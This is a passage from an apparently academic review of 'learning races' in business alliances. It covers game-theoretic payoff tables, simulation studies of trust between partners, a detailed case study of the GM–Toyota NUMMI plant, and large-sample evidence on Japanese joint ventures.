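A wider alliance turns private benefits into common ones, because markets where a firm would have used its partner's skills on its own become part of the joint business. When the alliance covers four markets, B has no outside market left in which to use A's skills. Partners who narrow an alliance to protect their know-how may give each other more reason to race to learn whatever is still visible.

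The table probably exaggerates the advantage of a wide alliance, because engineers who work together on four products will see more of each other's methods than engineers who work together on two. This would raise the private benefit in each outside market, but that benefit would have to rise from 2 to about 5.3 for A's ratio to be as high in the four-market alliance as in the two-market one.

*The Scope of Alliances* also defines private benefits more broadly, as those that go to some participants but not all. In a consortium of six firms, a gain that two members share would count as private. The paper also argues that studying an alliance in isolation may be a mistake, because some of its benefits depend on largely unrelated activities. Firm A's ratio, for example, depends on eight markets that the alliance agreement may not mention.

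### The learning dilemma

Partners can end up withholding knowledge even when both would do best by sharing it. According to *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma*, a good partner invites exploitation by firms that want as much of the joint learning as possible for themselves, but if firms behave like that, the alliance develops less knowledge for anyone to take. The framework predicts that what the partners learn will depend on how their strategies interact.

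A simple calculation shows how the five strategies might combine. It scores receptivity and transparency as 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low, and assumes that the amount a firm learns is its own receptivity multiplied by its partner's transparency. In each cell below, the first number is how much the row firm learns and the second is how much its partner learns.

| | Collaboration | Competition | Compromise | Accommodation | Avoidance |
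|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 9, 9 | 3, 9 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Competition | 9, 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 2 | 9, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Compromise | 6, 6 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Accommodation | 3, 9 | 1, 9 | 2, 6 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Avoidance | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two collaborators learn the most, 18 in total. When a competitor meets a collaborator, the total falls to 12, and the competitor gets three quarters of that. Two competitors learn only 6 between them, the same as two accommodating firms, which show each other everything but absorb little of it.

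Whatever its partner does, a firm learns as much by competing as by collaborating, because its own openness affects only how much its partner learns. It therefore has a reason to compete only if its partner's learning harms it. Suppose the two are rivals, and each loses half a point for every point its partner learns. If both collaborate, each gains 4.5 points (9 − 4.5). If one competes while the other collaborates, the competitor gains 7.5 and the collaborator loses 1.5. If both compete, each gains 1.5.

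This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. With these scores, the dilemma exists whenever each firm loses more than zero but less than one point for every point its partner learns. If each lost a full point, neither would gain anything from mutual collaboration, even if they trusted each other completely.

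The table covers only the transfer of knowledge the firms already have. If they also hoped to invent something together, a firm that competed would hurt itself too, because its partner would have less to work with and would contribute less. Each firm would then be less tempted to withhold knowledge.

*The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* predicts that collective learning will go better when partners have dealt with each other before, trust each other, think long term and have a lot to learn. A comparison of earlier case studies and surveys partly supports this framework. In Khanna and colleagues' terms, however, having a lot to learn should help if the benefits are mostly common but encourage a race if they are mostly private.

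### When the faster learner should hold back

A race also needs a partner that is willing to let the other firm learn from it. According to Arora and colleagues, Inkpen called the idea of a race to learn "largely unrealistic" in 2002 because it is unclear why a likely loser would join one. They try to answer this objection by letting the slower learner in their model choose not to share.

In the model, two firms decide whether to share knowledge, which costs each of them something. Afterwards they either finish their project together or separate, and each knows what it could now earn alone. If they stay together, they split the gain from cooperation equally, as in the earlier bargaining example. Neither firm can commit in advance to finishing the project, and no contract can force a firm to share. Arora and colleagues show that both firms will share only if:

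*Joint value − total cost of sharing ≥ gap between what the two firms could earn alone afterwards*

Suppose the project is worth 100, sharing costs each firm 20 (40 in total), and the slower learner could earn 10 alone afterwards. The left side of the condition is then 60. The faster learner could earn 80 alone if it absorbs everything it can, or 50 if it holds back.

| The faster learner | Gap | Its payoff if both share | Slower learner's payoff if both share | Do they share? |
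|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs everything it can | 70 | 65 | −5 | No |
| Holds back | 40 | 50 | 10 | Yes |

The faster learner cannot get the 65 it would like, because the slower one expects to lose 5 and refuses to share, so both get nothing from sharing. The faster learner gets 50 by holding back.

Racing pays when the firms are more alike. If the faster learner could earn at most 60 alone, the gap would be only 50, so the slower learner would share anyway. The faster learner should then absorb everything, since this gives it 55 instead of 50. If it could earn 75 alone even after holding back as much as possible, the gap would be 65 and the slower learner still would not share. Racing is therefore self-defeating only in the middle case, where the slower learner shares if the faster one holds back but not if it races.

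Holding back works only if the partner can see it and the firm cannot easily reverse it. Toyota, for example, separated the consultants who help its suppliers improve from its purchasing department. Suppliers can therefore show the consultants their operations without fearing that Toyota will then ask for a lower price. Arora and colleagues treat such barriers as limits on a firm's absorptive capacity, but Toyota restricts who can use the knowledge, and its consultants presumably learn as much as before.

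A slower learner can protect itself by sharing less while staying in the alliance. Arora and colleagues retell the case of Nypro, which worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Senior managers at Nypro opposed closer integration of the two engineering teams, even though the project required much joint problem-solving. Much of Nypro's technology had no patent protection, and the managers feared that Vistakon would develop alternatives to it or use what it learned to bargain over prices. The partners stayed together but shared less than they might have, a loss that a researcher would miss by looking only at broken alliances.

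### How a race unfolds over time

In an alliance with only common benefits, the partners can decide on spending together, as one firm would. Kapmeier (2003), in *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances*, describes a project with two milestones, following Khanna and colleagues and an earlier economic model of research. The partners spend at a constant rate until they reach the first milestone, then spend more because success has become more likely. If completing a project is worth 100 and each stage has a 50% chance of success, the project's expected value is 25 at the start and 50 once the first stage succeeds.

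Kapmeier suggests that such an alliance can still fail if it matters much more to one partner than to the other. A firm whose markets barely overlap with the alliance has less interest in keeping it going. A low relative scope could therefore weaken an alliance even if neither firm has private benefits to pursue.

His 2005 model adds private goals. Two companies form a research alliance in week 5 and aim for 30 patents, 15 each. Each company assigns 0.8 scientists per patent it seeks, or about 12 scientists for 15 patents. In the base run, neither company has private goals. The alliance completes 60% of its work by about week 17 and reaches its goal around week 30, and the partners trust each other throughout.

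Kapmeier then gives firm 1 a private goal of 10 patents in an unrelated business, for which it needs knowledge from the alliance. After week 10, as firm 1 nears this goal, its scientists become less open. Firm 2's scientists respond by sharing less, while its managers lose trust and begin to withdraw staff, which makes firm 1's managers distrustful too. These changes come too late to affect the result, and the alliance still meets its common goals, but by the end firm 2's managers have almost no trust in firm 1's.

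When firm 1 wants only 2 private patents, the alliance does much worse. Firm 1 reaches its private goal soon after the start and becomes less open with firm 2, which withdraws its scientists at about week 17. The alliance achieves only about 55% of its common goals, or roughly 8 patents for each firm instead of 15. Firm 1 gets more private patents than it sought, because useful knowledge keeps reaching its other business.

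| Firm 1's private goal | What happens to the alliance | Share of common goals met |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trust stays high | All |
| 10 patents | Trust collapses after most of the work is done | All |
| 2 patents | Firm 2 withdraws its scientists at about week 17 | About 55% |

The smaller private goal does more damage in Kapmeier's model because the goal also determines when firm 1 stops cooperating. A firm that wants 10 patents has to keep cooperating for longer, so the joint work is nearly complete by the time it stops. The damage depends on whether a firm finishes its private learning before or after the partners finish their joint work. The ratio of benefits does not show this timing, so the result only appears to contradict Khanna and colleagues.

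It is also hard to see why firm 1 becomes less open in the last scenario if it values the common patents at all. It gives up about seven of them, and the model does not show that it gains anything in return. Kapmeier says that firm 1 is not truly interested in the common patents, so the result describes a firm that behaves this way but does not explain why a firm would do so.

Kapmeier describes his findings as preliminary, and the exact numbers deserve little weight. His graph for the last scenario measures openness on a scale from 1 down to −4, though it is hard to see what openness below zero would mean. The sequence of events in the model is more believable than the figures. Kapmeier cites a similar case, an alliance between an American and an Indian firm. The Indian firm pulled out a considerable part of its resources, the American firm withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended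 soon afterwards.

Otto and Richardson (2004), in *Interorganizational Learning*, also simulated an alliance in which firms become less motivated to cooperate as they gain knowledge. They started one firm with knowledge of 0.6 and the other with 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the less knowledgeable firm as more selfish, and it ends up learning less. However, the two firms follow identical rules in the model and differ only in their starting knowledge. The less knowledgeable firm learns less mainly because its lower starting knowledge slows its learning, so the experiment is better evidence about absorptive capacity than about racing.

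### Are the models too simple for managers?

Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, found some of Khanna and colleagues' concepts interesting but objected that their reliance on simple economic models left the framework "somewhat disconnected from the process of alliance management". The framework does not account for engineers who answer a visitor's question without considering the ratio of private to common benefits, or for firms that have a strong incentive to race but learn nothing because they sent the wrong people.

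Khanna and colleagues replied in *The economic modeling of strategy process* (2000) that their model describes process, meaning how firms behave as an alliance develops. They argued that the "clean models" of economics and the "dirty hands" of researchers who study firms up close are complementary. Their original article had also suggested why firms might depart from the behaviour that is best in theory.

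The reply is a convincing defence of using models in research. A model can predict which partner will lose interest first, and a case study can check whether that happened and whether the managers' reasons matched those in the model. For instance, if firms with many outside markets brought their engineers home no earlier than their partners did, that would count against the theory.

Inkpen's objection is stronger if the framework is supposed to guide managers. To calculate a partner's ratio, a manager would have to know how much the partner could earn by using a skill elsewhere, and the partner has good reason to hide this. The partner may not know either, as in Kapmeier's last scenario, where firm 1 found more uses for the alliance's knowledge than it had planned. Managers can still apply the framework roughly, because they can usually find out which other markets a partner is in and consider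 whether their own firm's skills would be useful there.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

The prisoner's dilemma above assumes that two firms meet once. Suppose instead that they may work together on further projects, and that each will collaborate until the other competes and then compete from then on. A firm that competes gains 7.5 now instead of 4.5, but only 1.5 instead of 4.5 on each later project. It gains an extra 3 now and loses 3 on each later project, so competing is better only if the firm expects fewer than one further project on average. Collaboration is therefore worthwhile when the chance of another project after each one is at least 50%.

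Learning makes collaboration harder to sustain than in an ordinary repeated game, because each project leaves less to learn from the next. If later collaboration were worth only 2.5 per project, a firm that competed would lose only 1 on each later project. The chance of another project would then have to be at least 75% to keep the firm collaborating. A firm that knows the current project is the last has no such reason to collaborate.

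Reputation can help in that case, because a firm that has nothing left to learn from one partner may still need others. Kapmeier points out that firms often form repeat alliances based on earlier experience, and he argues that firm 1 would struggle to find new research partners after either scenario. His model does not simulate this. It ends with firm 2's distrust, and he assumes the rest of the industry would hear about it.

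Other firms would also have to believe firm 2's account. A company that didn't get what it wanted from an alliance has a reason to blame its partner, and firm 1 could say that the project had run out of ideas. In both scenarios, firm 2 became suspicious because firm 1's scientists stopped talking. If they had kept answering questions until the project ended, firm 1 could have taken the same knowledge to its other business without losing anyone's trust.

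## What did Toyota and General Motors learn at NUMMI?

NUMMI, the California car plant that General Motors (GM) and Toyota opened together in 1984, looks like an alliance that should have become a learning race. The partners were the world's largest and third-largest carmakers, and they competed for many of the same customers. The plant made only a small share of either firm's cars, so each had plenty of other business in which to use what it learned. Documents from the 1980s support only part of the usual account, which is that Toyota quickly learned how to run a factory in America while GM learned little from Toyota. Much of the rest comes from people looking back on the venture long afterwards.

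### The agreement to reopen Fremont

Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, reports that Toyota began looking for an American partner in 1980 and approached Ford before GM. The heads of Toyota and GM met in March 1982, according to Toyota (1984). In February 1983 they signed a memorandum to make a small car at Fremont, near San Francisco, where GM had just closed a factory.

Each firm owned half of the venture and appointed half of its board. GM contributed the factory, Toyota contributed $100 million in cash, and the venture itself raised another $250 million, according to *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997). Toyota designed the car, a version of its Corolla, and ran the factory. GM sold the car as the Chevrolet Nova, and from 1986 the plant also made cars for Toyota to sell. A NUMMI employee quoted by Lean Blog (2006) described NUMMI as basically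 a Toyota plant and said that, apart from the board, "we do not see a lot of the GM side".

GM needed a small car that it could sell at a profit, and it wanted to see how Toyota made cars, but it is uncertain how much learning mattered to it. John Shook, who joined Toyota in 1983 and helped train NUMMI's workers, later wrote that learning was perhaps less important to GM at the time than getting the car and using its idle factory. He was writing for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods. In 1984, Michael Pertschuk, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly thought GM mainly wanted a popular, well-made car for less than it would cost to build one alone. GM also had a reason to stress learning, because antitrust officials could count it as a benefit of the venture. GM's intent to learn, in Hamel's sense, may therefore have been weaker than the public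 case for NUMMI implied.

According to a NUMMI publication, Toyota wanted a partner to gain experience with unionised American workers and American suppliers, and to ease trade tension between the United States and Japan. Adler thinks Toyota would have preferred to avoid the United Auto Workers, but GM offered no other site. Learning about suppliers mattered more to Toyota. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's president, told Adler that information about them was one of GM's biggest contributions, and that a Japanese newcomer could hardly have got it otherwise.

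### What the Federal Trade Commission allowed

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American antitrust law, approved the venture in April 1984 by three votes to two. Its order, *In the Matter of General Motors Corporation, et al* (1984), limited NUMMI to a single factory unit able to make about 250,000 cars a year and allowed production for at most 12 years. The order also restricted the exchange of nonpublic information.

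| Information about new cars | Could the partners exchange it? |
|---|---|
| Prices of either firm's cars or parts | No, except in ordinary dealings between supplier and customer |
| Marketing plans | No |
| Costs | Only for parts supplied to NUMMI, and only where NUMMI needed it |
| Sales and production plans | Only for NUMMI's own car, and only where NUMMI needed it |
| Design and engineering of NUMMI's car | Only where NUMMI needed it |

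The partners had to log every meeting at which they discussed the permitted subjects and keep the logs for six years. Each year, the managers responsible for the venture had to sign a statement that they understood the order and would comply.

The list does not include manufacturing methods. The FTC's chairman, James Miller, counted GM's chance to learn Japanese methods as one of the venture's three main benefits. The restrictions were meant to stop the partners from fixing prices together, so they hardly explain why GM was slow to learn about teamwork or quality.

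A limit on GM's staff at NUMMI may have mattered more. Adler writes that GM could have only a limited number of its own people there and attributes this to the FTC, but the FTC's order contains no such limit. The restriction probably came from GM's settlement of a lawsuit by Chrysler. Adler says elsewhere that GM agreed in that settlement, among other things, that its people would serve on NUMMI's staff for only eight years.

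The two commissioners who voted against the venture doubted that the rules would work. Pertschuk expected some exchanges to be too casual for anyone to record, the same problem Hamel and his colleagues saw in daily contact between engineers. Patricia Bailey pointed out that Toyota had already given GM detailed product information and suggestions about retail prices during the negotiations. Pertschuk also questioned whether GM needed Toyota, since it could have learned similar methods from a smaller Japanese firm such as Isuzu, in which it already owned a large stake.

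By 1993 the FTC was less worried. It lifted the 12-year limit on the venture, as the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Extends GM-Toyota Venture* (1993) reported.

### The plant's results

The old Fremont factory had been one of GM's worst for quality, productivity and labour relations. NUMMI hired about 2,200 hourly workers over its first 20 months, and roughly 85% of them had worked there under GM. The management changed much more than the workforce did, which makes the two factories unusually easy to compare.

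John Krafcik, a former NUMMI quality engineer, made the best-known comparison in 1986. He compared NUMMI with Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan on which it was closely modelled, and with a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. His study later grew into an international survey of assembly plants, according to MacDuffie and Pil (2012). Adler reproduces the main figures.

| | GM-Framingham | GM-Fremont (1978) | NUMMI | Toyota-Takaoka |
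|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per car | 40.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Labour hours per car, adjusted | 30.8 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Reliability score (higher is better) | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Floor space (square feet per car per year) | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Adler prints the adjusted total for GM-Fremont as 48.5 hours, but this must be an error, because its two parts (24.2 hours of hourly labour and 4.9 of salaried labour) add up to 29.1.

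The unadjusted figures suggest that NUMMI needed 52% fewer hours per car than GM-Fremont, but the old factory made different cars with different equipment. When Krafcik adjusted for the size of the cars, their options, the number of welds, the use of robots and workers' break times, the difference fell to 33%. More than half of the original gap in hours therefore came from these factors, not from how well people worked. A saving of a third with mostly the same workers is still very large, and NUMMI came within 9% of Takaoka.

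Absenteeism also fell, from 20% to 25% at GM-Fremont to about 3% at NUMMI. GM-Fremont had more than 700 outstanding grievances when it closed, whereas NUMMI's workers filed only about 30 in the first four years.

NUMMI's record on defects was good but less consistent. In surveys by the research firm J.D. Power, buyers of NUMMI's cars reported 117 problems per 100 cars in 1989, against an industry average of 151. The figure rose to 145 in 1990, slightly worse than average, after a new model brought in new suppliers. In 1991 it returned to 117, against an average of 140.

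Several things besides Toyota's methods could have contributed to these results. About 40% of the workers who lost their jobs at GM-Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and some NUMMI workers told Adler that they worked hard because they feared another closure. George Nano, a union official at the plant, replied that many other factories had closed without improving afterwards, because their managers had not changed. The car was also easy to build, and Toyota had already solved many of its production problems in Japan. But NUMMI's workers were about ten years older than Takaoka's, which should have made their jobs harder.

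The factory performed well, but the alliance was not a commercial success. The Nova sold poorly, NUMMI used only 58.6% of its capacity in 1988, and it had still not broken even in 1991. These results gave sceptical managers elsewhere in GM reasons to dismiss the plant. Those managers also could not easily tell which of the plant's many differences had made it efficient.

### What Toyota learned

Toyota's managers did not know how much of their system would work in America. At a Toyota plant, a worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord, and the assembly line stops if nobody solves the problem within 60 seconds. Traditional GM factories did not let workers stop the line. Higashi recalled that Toyota's managers argued heavily over installing the cord at NUMMI, because they wondered whether workers would pull it just to rest.

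Toyota decided to copy its production system as closely as possible and adapt the management around it. The production practices it copied included keeping small stocks of parts, giving precise instructions for each task, and constantly making small improvements. The changes to management mostly concerned employment. In Japan, Toyota's promise of job security was largely unwritten, but NUMMI's contract with the union set out what the company would do before it laid anyone off, such as cutting managers' pay. When weak sales led NUMMI to slow the line in 1987, it had 264 more workers than it needed. Instead of laying them off, it assigned them to training, improvement projects and preparations for a new model.

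Toyota took longer to learn how to work with American managers and suppliers. The managers were used to spending their department's budget as they liked, and Toyota needed almost a year to work out a form of its consensus decision-making that they could accept. Suppliers reacted very badly at first to a customer that offered long-term relationships but still expected them to compete for each order. Higashi said the suppliers began to understand after two years.

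Adler and colleagues admit that these debates are difficult to reconstruct. Higashi described them after the plant had succeeded, so his account may make Toyota's choices look more orderly than they were. How Toyota transferred what it learned is easier to establish. It sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators to NUMMI for three to five years, supported by 30 to 60 trainers who left after three months. Some trainers returned to Japan, and others went to Toyota's own plants in Kentucky and Ontario. If Toyota replaced all the trainers every three months, 120 to 240 of them would have gained experience in an American factory in a year.

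Toyota learned mostly about its own methods and which of them depended on being in Japan. It learned this mainly from workers, union officials and suppliers. Little of it came from GM, apart from information about suppliers, and Toyota did not need to absorb GM's way of making cars.

### Why GM struggled to use what it saw

Adler counts only 16 GM managers who went to NUMMI for the first three-year stint. GM chose them carefully for their humility and ability to listen as well as their experience. It also opened a liaison office that arranged short tours for GM staff and circulated material about the plant's methods. The Stanford GSB teaching case *New United Motors Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI)* describes how Jamie Hresko, an experienced GM manager, spent several weeks working on the assembly line as an operator.

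Some people at GM understood the plant early. In a confidential report from January 1987, quoted in Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), a GM study team concluded that the key to NUMMI's success was "not its tools or techniques, but the management philosophy that gives meaning to them". The report is stronger evidence than later memories because the team wrote it before anyone knew what GM would do with the lessons. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, part of GM had recognised the value of Toyota's knowledge, so the failure came mainly in assimilating and applying it. For example, a plant manager who read that trust is essential would still have to find out how to create it.

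GM first tried to copy individual tools. According to a summary of Inkpen (2008), in *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures*, GM installed andon cords and error-prevention devices in its own factories. This failed because the tools depend on a team structure that those factories lacked.

At NUMMI, a worker who pulled the cord to signal a problem got help from a team leader, who looked after only five to seven people. The team could then change its own instructions to prevent the problem from recurring. NUMMI had no industrial engineers to set working methods, whereas GM-Fremont had employed 82. Workers could also suggest a faster method without fear that a colleague would lose their job. Workers had much less reason to pull the cord in a factory where engineers wrote the instructions, supervisors looked for someone to blame, and layoffs were common. The plant would also learn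 less when they did pull it. This illustrates Lane and Lubatkin's point that a student firm learns more easily from a teacher with a similar structure.

Another obstacle was that GM's managers thought they already knew some of this. A GM veteran told the Lean Enterprise Institute that GM had tried teams before, so NUMMI's teams did not look new. It took the company many years to understand the role of team leaders and how managers had to behave for teams to work. Prior knowledge usually helps a firm learn, but here the familiar word "team" seems to have kept GM from seeing that NUMMI's practice was different.

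The managers who came back could not correct this alone. Inkpen found that the first group of returning advisers became isolated because their colleagues did not share their vocabulary or agree that GM needed to change. Little of what the advisers had learned reached the people who could use it.

Later recollections fit this picture. In Lean Blog's *Lessons from NUMMI’s Closing* (2010), Larry Spiegel, a GM manager with NUMMI experience, recalls that an early attempt to spread Toyota's system to GM's plant in Van Nuys, California, failed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches* reports that people at other GM plants resisted changes that threatened seniority rights and executive parking spaces. It also repeats a story from Jeffrey Liker, a writer on Toyota, about a vice-president who ordered a manager to make a GM plant look like NUMMI. Hindsight may have shaped these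 stories, because people told them around the time the plant closed, when they already knew that GM had declined and were looking for reasons.

Helper and Henderson (2016) put more of the blame on senior management. They argue that GM's long history of success led its leaders to deny or misread the threat from Japan, even though scholars and journalists had described Japanese methods in detail and GM could see them first-hand. A simple lack of information is therefore an unlikely explanation.

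### What GM changed later

GM eventually adopted much of what it had seen at NUMMI. Jack Smith, who had led GM's side in the negotiations over the venture, became chief executive in 1992. That year GM built a new plant in Eisenach, Germany, which used Toyota-style methods from the start. When GM decided in 1996 to build factories in Poland, China, Thailand and Argentina, Smith insisted that all four run on the same system. The GM veteran told the Lean Enterprise Institute that staff from GM's regions met at Eisenach to design it.

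*Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005) concludes that GM had greatly improved its quality and productivity relative to its main rivals, and that knowledge passed from Toyota to NUMMI and from NUMMI to GM was a key factor. Inkpen's 2008 article offers two explanations for how the transfer finally worked. The main one is that GM set up systematic ways of moving knowledge, which overcame its stickiness and the uncertainty about what caused NUMMI's results. The other is that GM's managers found out what worked by trial and error.

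The two explanations are compatible. The failed attempts to install cords could have taught GM that it needed teams first, and a common system then gave it a way to spread that lesson. If so, the early years were less wasteful than they looked, although the lesson was expensive and the 1987 report had come close to stating it.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement GM owed to NUMMI. The manager who led Eisenach had trained at CAMI, a Canadian plant that GM ran with Suzuki, so some of GM's knowledge came through a different alliance. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* notes that GM, Ford and Chrysler all gained ground in 1993, and attributes this partly to exchange rates and partly to what all three had learned from Japan. Ford and Chrysler did so without NUMMI. Inkpen's comparison of GM with its rivals helps, but a case study of one firm cannot show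 how much GM would have improved without the plant.

GM could have learned from NUMMI even though it went bankrupt in 2009 and the plant closed the following spring. A carmaker with efficient factories can still fail because of its debts, its pension costs or a collapse in sales. Even at NUMMI, where Toyota was in charge, the know-how had to be maintained. When Lean Blog's author visited in 2005, staff told him that they were having to relearn and retrain in Toyota's production system.

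### Was the learning one-sided?

Toyota learned sooner than GM. It could send trainers from NUMMI straight to new plants in Kentucky and Ontario, while GM took about 12 years to require a common system even for its new factories. Toyota's stronger interest in learning and the number of people it sent to NUMMI probably explain part of the gap.

The two firms also faced different tasks. Toyota already understood its system and had to find out which parts would work in a new country. It could then apply the answer in factories with no established habits. GM had to learn a system it did not understand and introduce it into dozens of factories where managers, engineers and union officials had reasons to keep the old one. GM's record supports this explanation, since one of its first clear successes came at Eisenach, a new plant. A lack of interest alone would not obviously explain why starting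 with a new plant helped so much.

For that reason, speed is a poor measure of which partner was the better learner, though it does matter for who gained. Toyota could use what it had learned to compete with GM in America for about a decade before GM applied much of what it had learned from Toyota. But Toyota could have entered the country without NUMMI. Bailey noted in 1983 that Honda and Nissan had already begun to manufacture there. Toyota would probably have built American factories anyway, perhaps later and with more mistakes.

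There is little sign that either firm was racing to outlearn the other. Toyota taught its methods to GM's managers as well as its own workers, and GM's staff could tour the plant and take its materials home. Toyota may have felt safe sharing its methods because they were so hard to copy, but it also needed American managers to understand them for the plant to work.

Toyota also stayed in the venture after it had learned what it wanted. In 1990, when it already had experience of American workers and suppliers, it announced a further $350 million investment to make trucks at NUMMI, and it remained for another two decades. GM's behaviour looks even less like a learning race. A firm trying to learn quickly would have sent more people, or at least given those who returned jobs in which they could use what they knew.

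Khanna and colleagues' ratio of private to common benefits would have predicted more rivalry than occurred, because both firms had large businesses outside the venture and NUMMI itself earned little. This may have been partly because the partners wanted different knowledge. Toyota could learn about American workers without taking anything from GM, and GM could learn Toyota's methods without making Toyota worse at them. GM's improvement would eventually make it a stronger competitor, but by then Toyota had its own American plants and no longer needed GM's help.

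## How common are learning races, and who gains from them?

NUMMI is a single case and Hamel studied only nine alliances, so neither can show how often alliances turn into races. Other researchers have followed hundreds of alliances, but none of the studies below counts races directly, because patents and lists of closed ventures don't show whether the partners were hurrying to learn first. Large samples can show how often partners learn from each other at all, and how often one of them leaves once it has had time to learn. If either is uncommon, races that end in departure must be uncommon too.

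### How often partners grow more alike

Mowery and colleagues found that technological overlap, measured by how often partners' patents cite each other, rose in 191 of their 792 alliances, or 24%. It fell or stayed the same in the other 601. They do not report in how many it fell, and some of these partners may never have cited each other's patents.

| Form of alliance | Alliances | Pairs that grew more alike | Share |
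|---|---|---|---|
| Equity joint ventures | 132 | about 39 | 30% |
| Two-way contracts, such as joint development | 434 | about 113 | 26% |
| One-way contracts, such as licences | 226 | about 39 | 17% |
| All | 792 | 191 | 24% |

The counts for each form are estimates calculated from averages in the article. Among the pairs that grew more alike, overlap also rose more in joint ventures than in contracts, and more in two-way contracts than in one-way ones. This makes sense if firms often pay for a licence to avoid developing the technology themselves.

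Even 24% may overstate how often partners learned, because some pairs would have grown more alike without an alliance. On average, overlap between partners rose by only 0.06 percentage points more than overlap between random pairs of unallied firms, a difference that could easily be chance. But the average size of the change, whether up or down, was 0.62 percentage points larger for partners than for the random pairs, which is hard to explain by chance. Mowery and colleagues conclude that some alliances bring partners' technologies together while others let the partners specialise, and that the two effects cancel out in the average.

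The evidence for specialisation depends partly on one unusual pair. Rises in the share of citations that firms gave their partners add up to about 393 percentage points, and falls add up to about 217. The unusual pair accounts for 50 points of the falls, because one firm gave half its citations to its partner before the alliance and none afterwards.

Mowery and colleagues also found no evidence that Japanese firms learn more from alliances than other firms do. If anything, Japanese firms learned slightly less from American partners than other foreign firms did, although this difference could be due to chance. The study's estimates imply that a Japanese firm and its American partner learned almost equally, with the American firm ahead by about 0.1 percentage points.

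This test included only the 191 pairs that grew more alike. Japanese firms are more common among those pairs than in the whole sample, so alliances with them may have led to learning more often, on one side or both. Citations are also a poor measure of what a firm does with knowledge it has acquired. Mowery and colleagues cite a 1988 survey by Mansfield in which Japanese firms were better than American ones at commercialising technology from outside. A Japanese advantage in applying knowledge, the last of Cohen and Levinthal's three steps, might not appear in patents.

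Larger firms seemed to learn less. Each doubling of a firm's sales was associated with a gain about 0.3 percentage points smaller. The measure may explain part of this, because a large firm cites so many patents that even a partner it learns a lot from will account for a small share of its citations.

### Why a firm might not want to learn

If most partners do not grow more alike, they may have failed to learn or never have tried. Grant and Baden-Fuller give a reason to expect that they never tried, arguing that alliances mainly help firms apply knowledge efficiently.

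First, a complex product needs more kinds of knowledge than one firm can easily maintain. A maker of electric scooters needs to know about batteries, motors, brakes and software. If it allies with a battery firm, each can stay good at its own part. Second, a firm often knows more than its own products can use. If the battery firm makes cells only for power tools, an alliance on scooters gives it another use for its knowledge.

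The argument is stronger when a firm is unsure what it will need to know. Suppose learning to make batteries would cost the scooter firm 30, while using its partner's skill costs 5 a year. Learning is cheaper only if the firm needs the skill for more than six years, and by then scooters may no longer use batteries. A firm that spends three years learning may also reach the market after its rivals. But this assumes the price stays at 5. A partner that knows the scooter firm has no alternative may ask for 8, and then learning is cheaper after less than four years.

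If Grant and Baden-Fuller are right, partners should usually not grow more alike, and a firm should not spend much more on visiting engineers than it needs to coordinate the work. After the alliance, it should still buy what its partner used to supply. If chip designers regularly opened factories after working with a manufacturer, that would count against their theory. A few such cases would not refute it, since Grant and Baden-Fuller do not claim that access is the only advantage of alliances.

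Mowery and colleagues report results that fit the theory reasonably well. They also cite a 1996 study by Nakamura, Shaver and Yeung, which found that some partners in American-Japanese joint ventures became more alike and others less alike. Neither study rules out failed attempts to learn.

### Were Japanese joint ventures Trojan horses?

Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, assembled a full set of Japanese firms with joint ventures in the United States, tracked the ventures over time, and found that the Japanese partners did not behave as the Trojan horse comparison predicts. Some writers had made this comparison because they saw joint ventures as a way for one partner to get inside the other, take its knowledge and leave.

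Ishii and Hennart (2009), in *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe*, asked the same question about Europe. They listed every two-partner Japanese-European venture that was manufacturing there in 1987 and recorded what had happened to it by 1996. If the Japanese firms wanted to take knowledge, they would be expected to dissolve the ventures as soon as they had it. If they wanted each partner to specialise in what it did best, the ventures would be expected to last. More of the ventures followed the pattern expected from specialisation.

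Ishii and Hennart compared how many ventures followed each path, so their result allows for a minority of Trojan horses. That minority may be smaller than the count implies, since ventures also end for reasons other than theft of knowledge, such as a fall in demand. However, a Japanese firm that copied its partner's methods and then stayed for the profits would have counted as a specialist. The evidence that Japanese firms did not learn and then leave is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did not learn.

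The general failure rate of joint ventures is even weaker evidence of learning races. Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998), in *The Impact of Joint Venture Status on the Longevity of Japanese Stakes*, note that well-known studies find that between one third and two thirds of international joint ventures break up. They argue that these figures are hard to interpret, partly because every foreign affiliate faces ordinary business risk. For example, if 45% of joint ventures and 35% of factories with a single foreign owner closed within ten years, conflict between partners could explain at most the difference of ten percentage points.

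To see whether Japanese firms gained anything lasting from American partners, Hennart, Roehl and Hagen (2002) compared those that first entered the United States through a joint venture with those that entered alone. They found no evidence that the two groups grew differently afterwards. If the joint-venture firms had captured valuable knowledge from their partners, they might have grown faster. But firms that knew little about America had more reason to seek a partner and might have grown more slowly without one, so equal growth could mean that they had learned enough to catch up.

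After the American results, Zeng and Hennart (2002) worked towards a new framework for managing alliances in *From learning races to cooperative specialization*. A manager who expects a learning race will try to reveal little and learn fast, whereas one who expects specialisation will worry more about whether each partner keeps improving at its own task.

### Rivals with different skills

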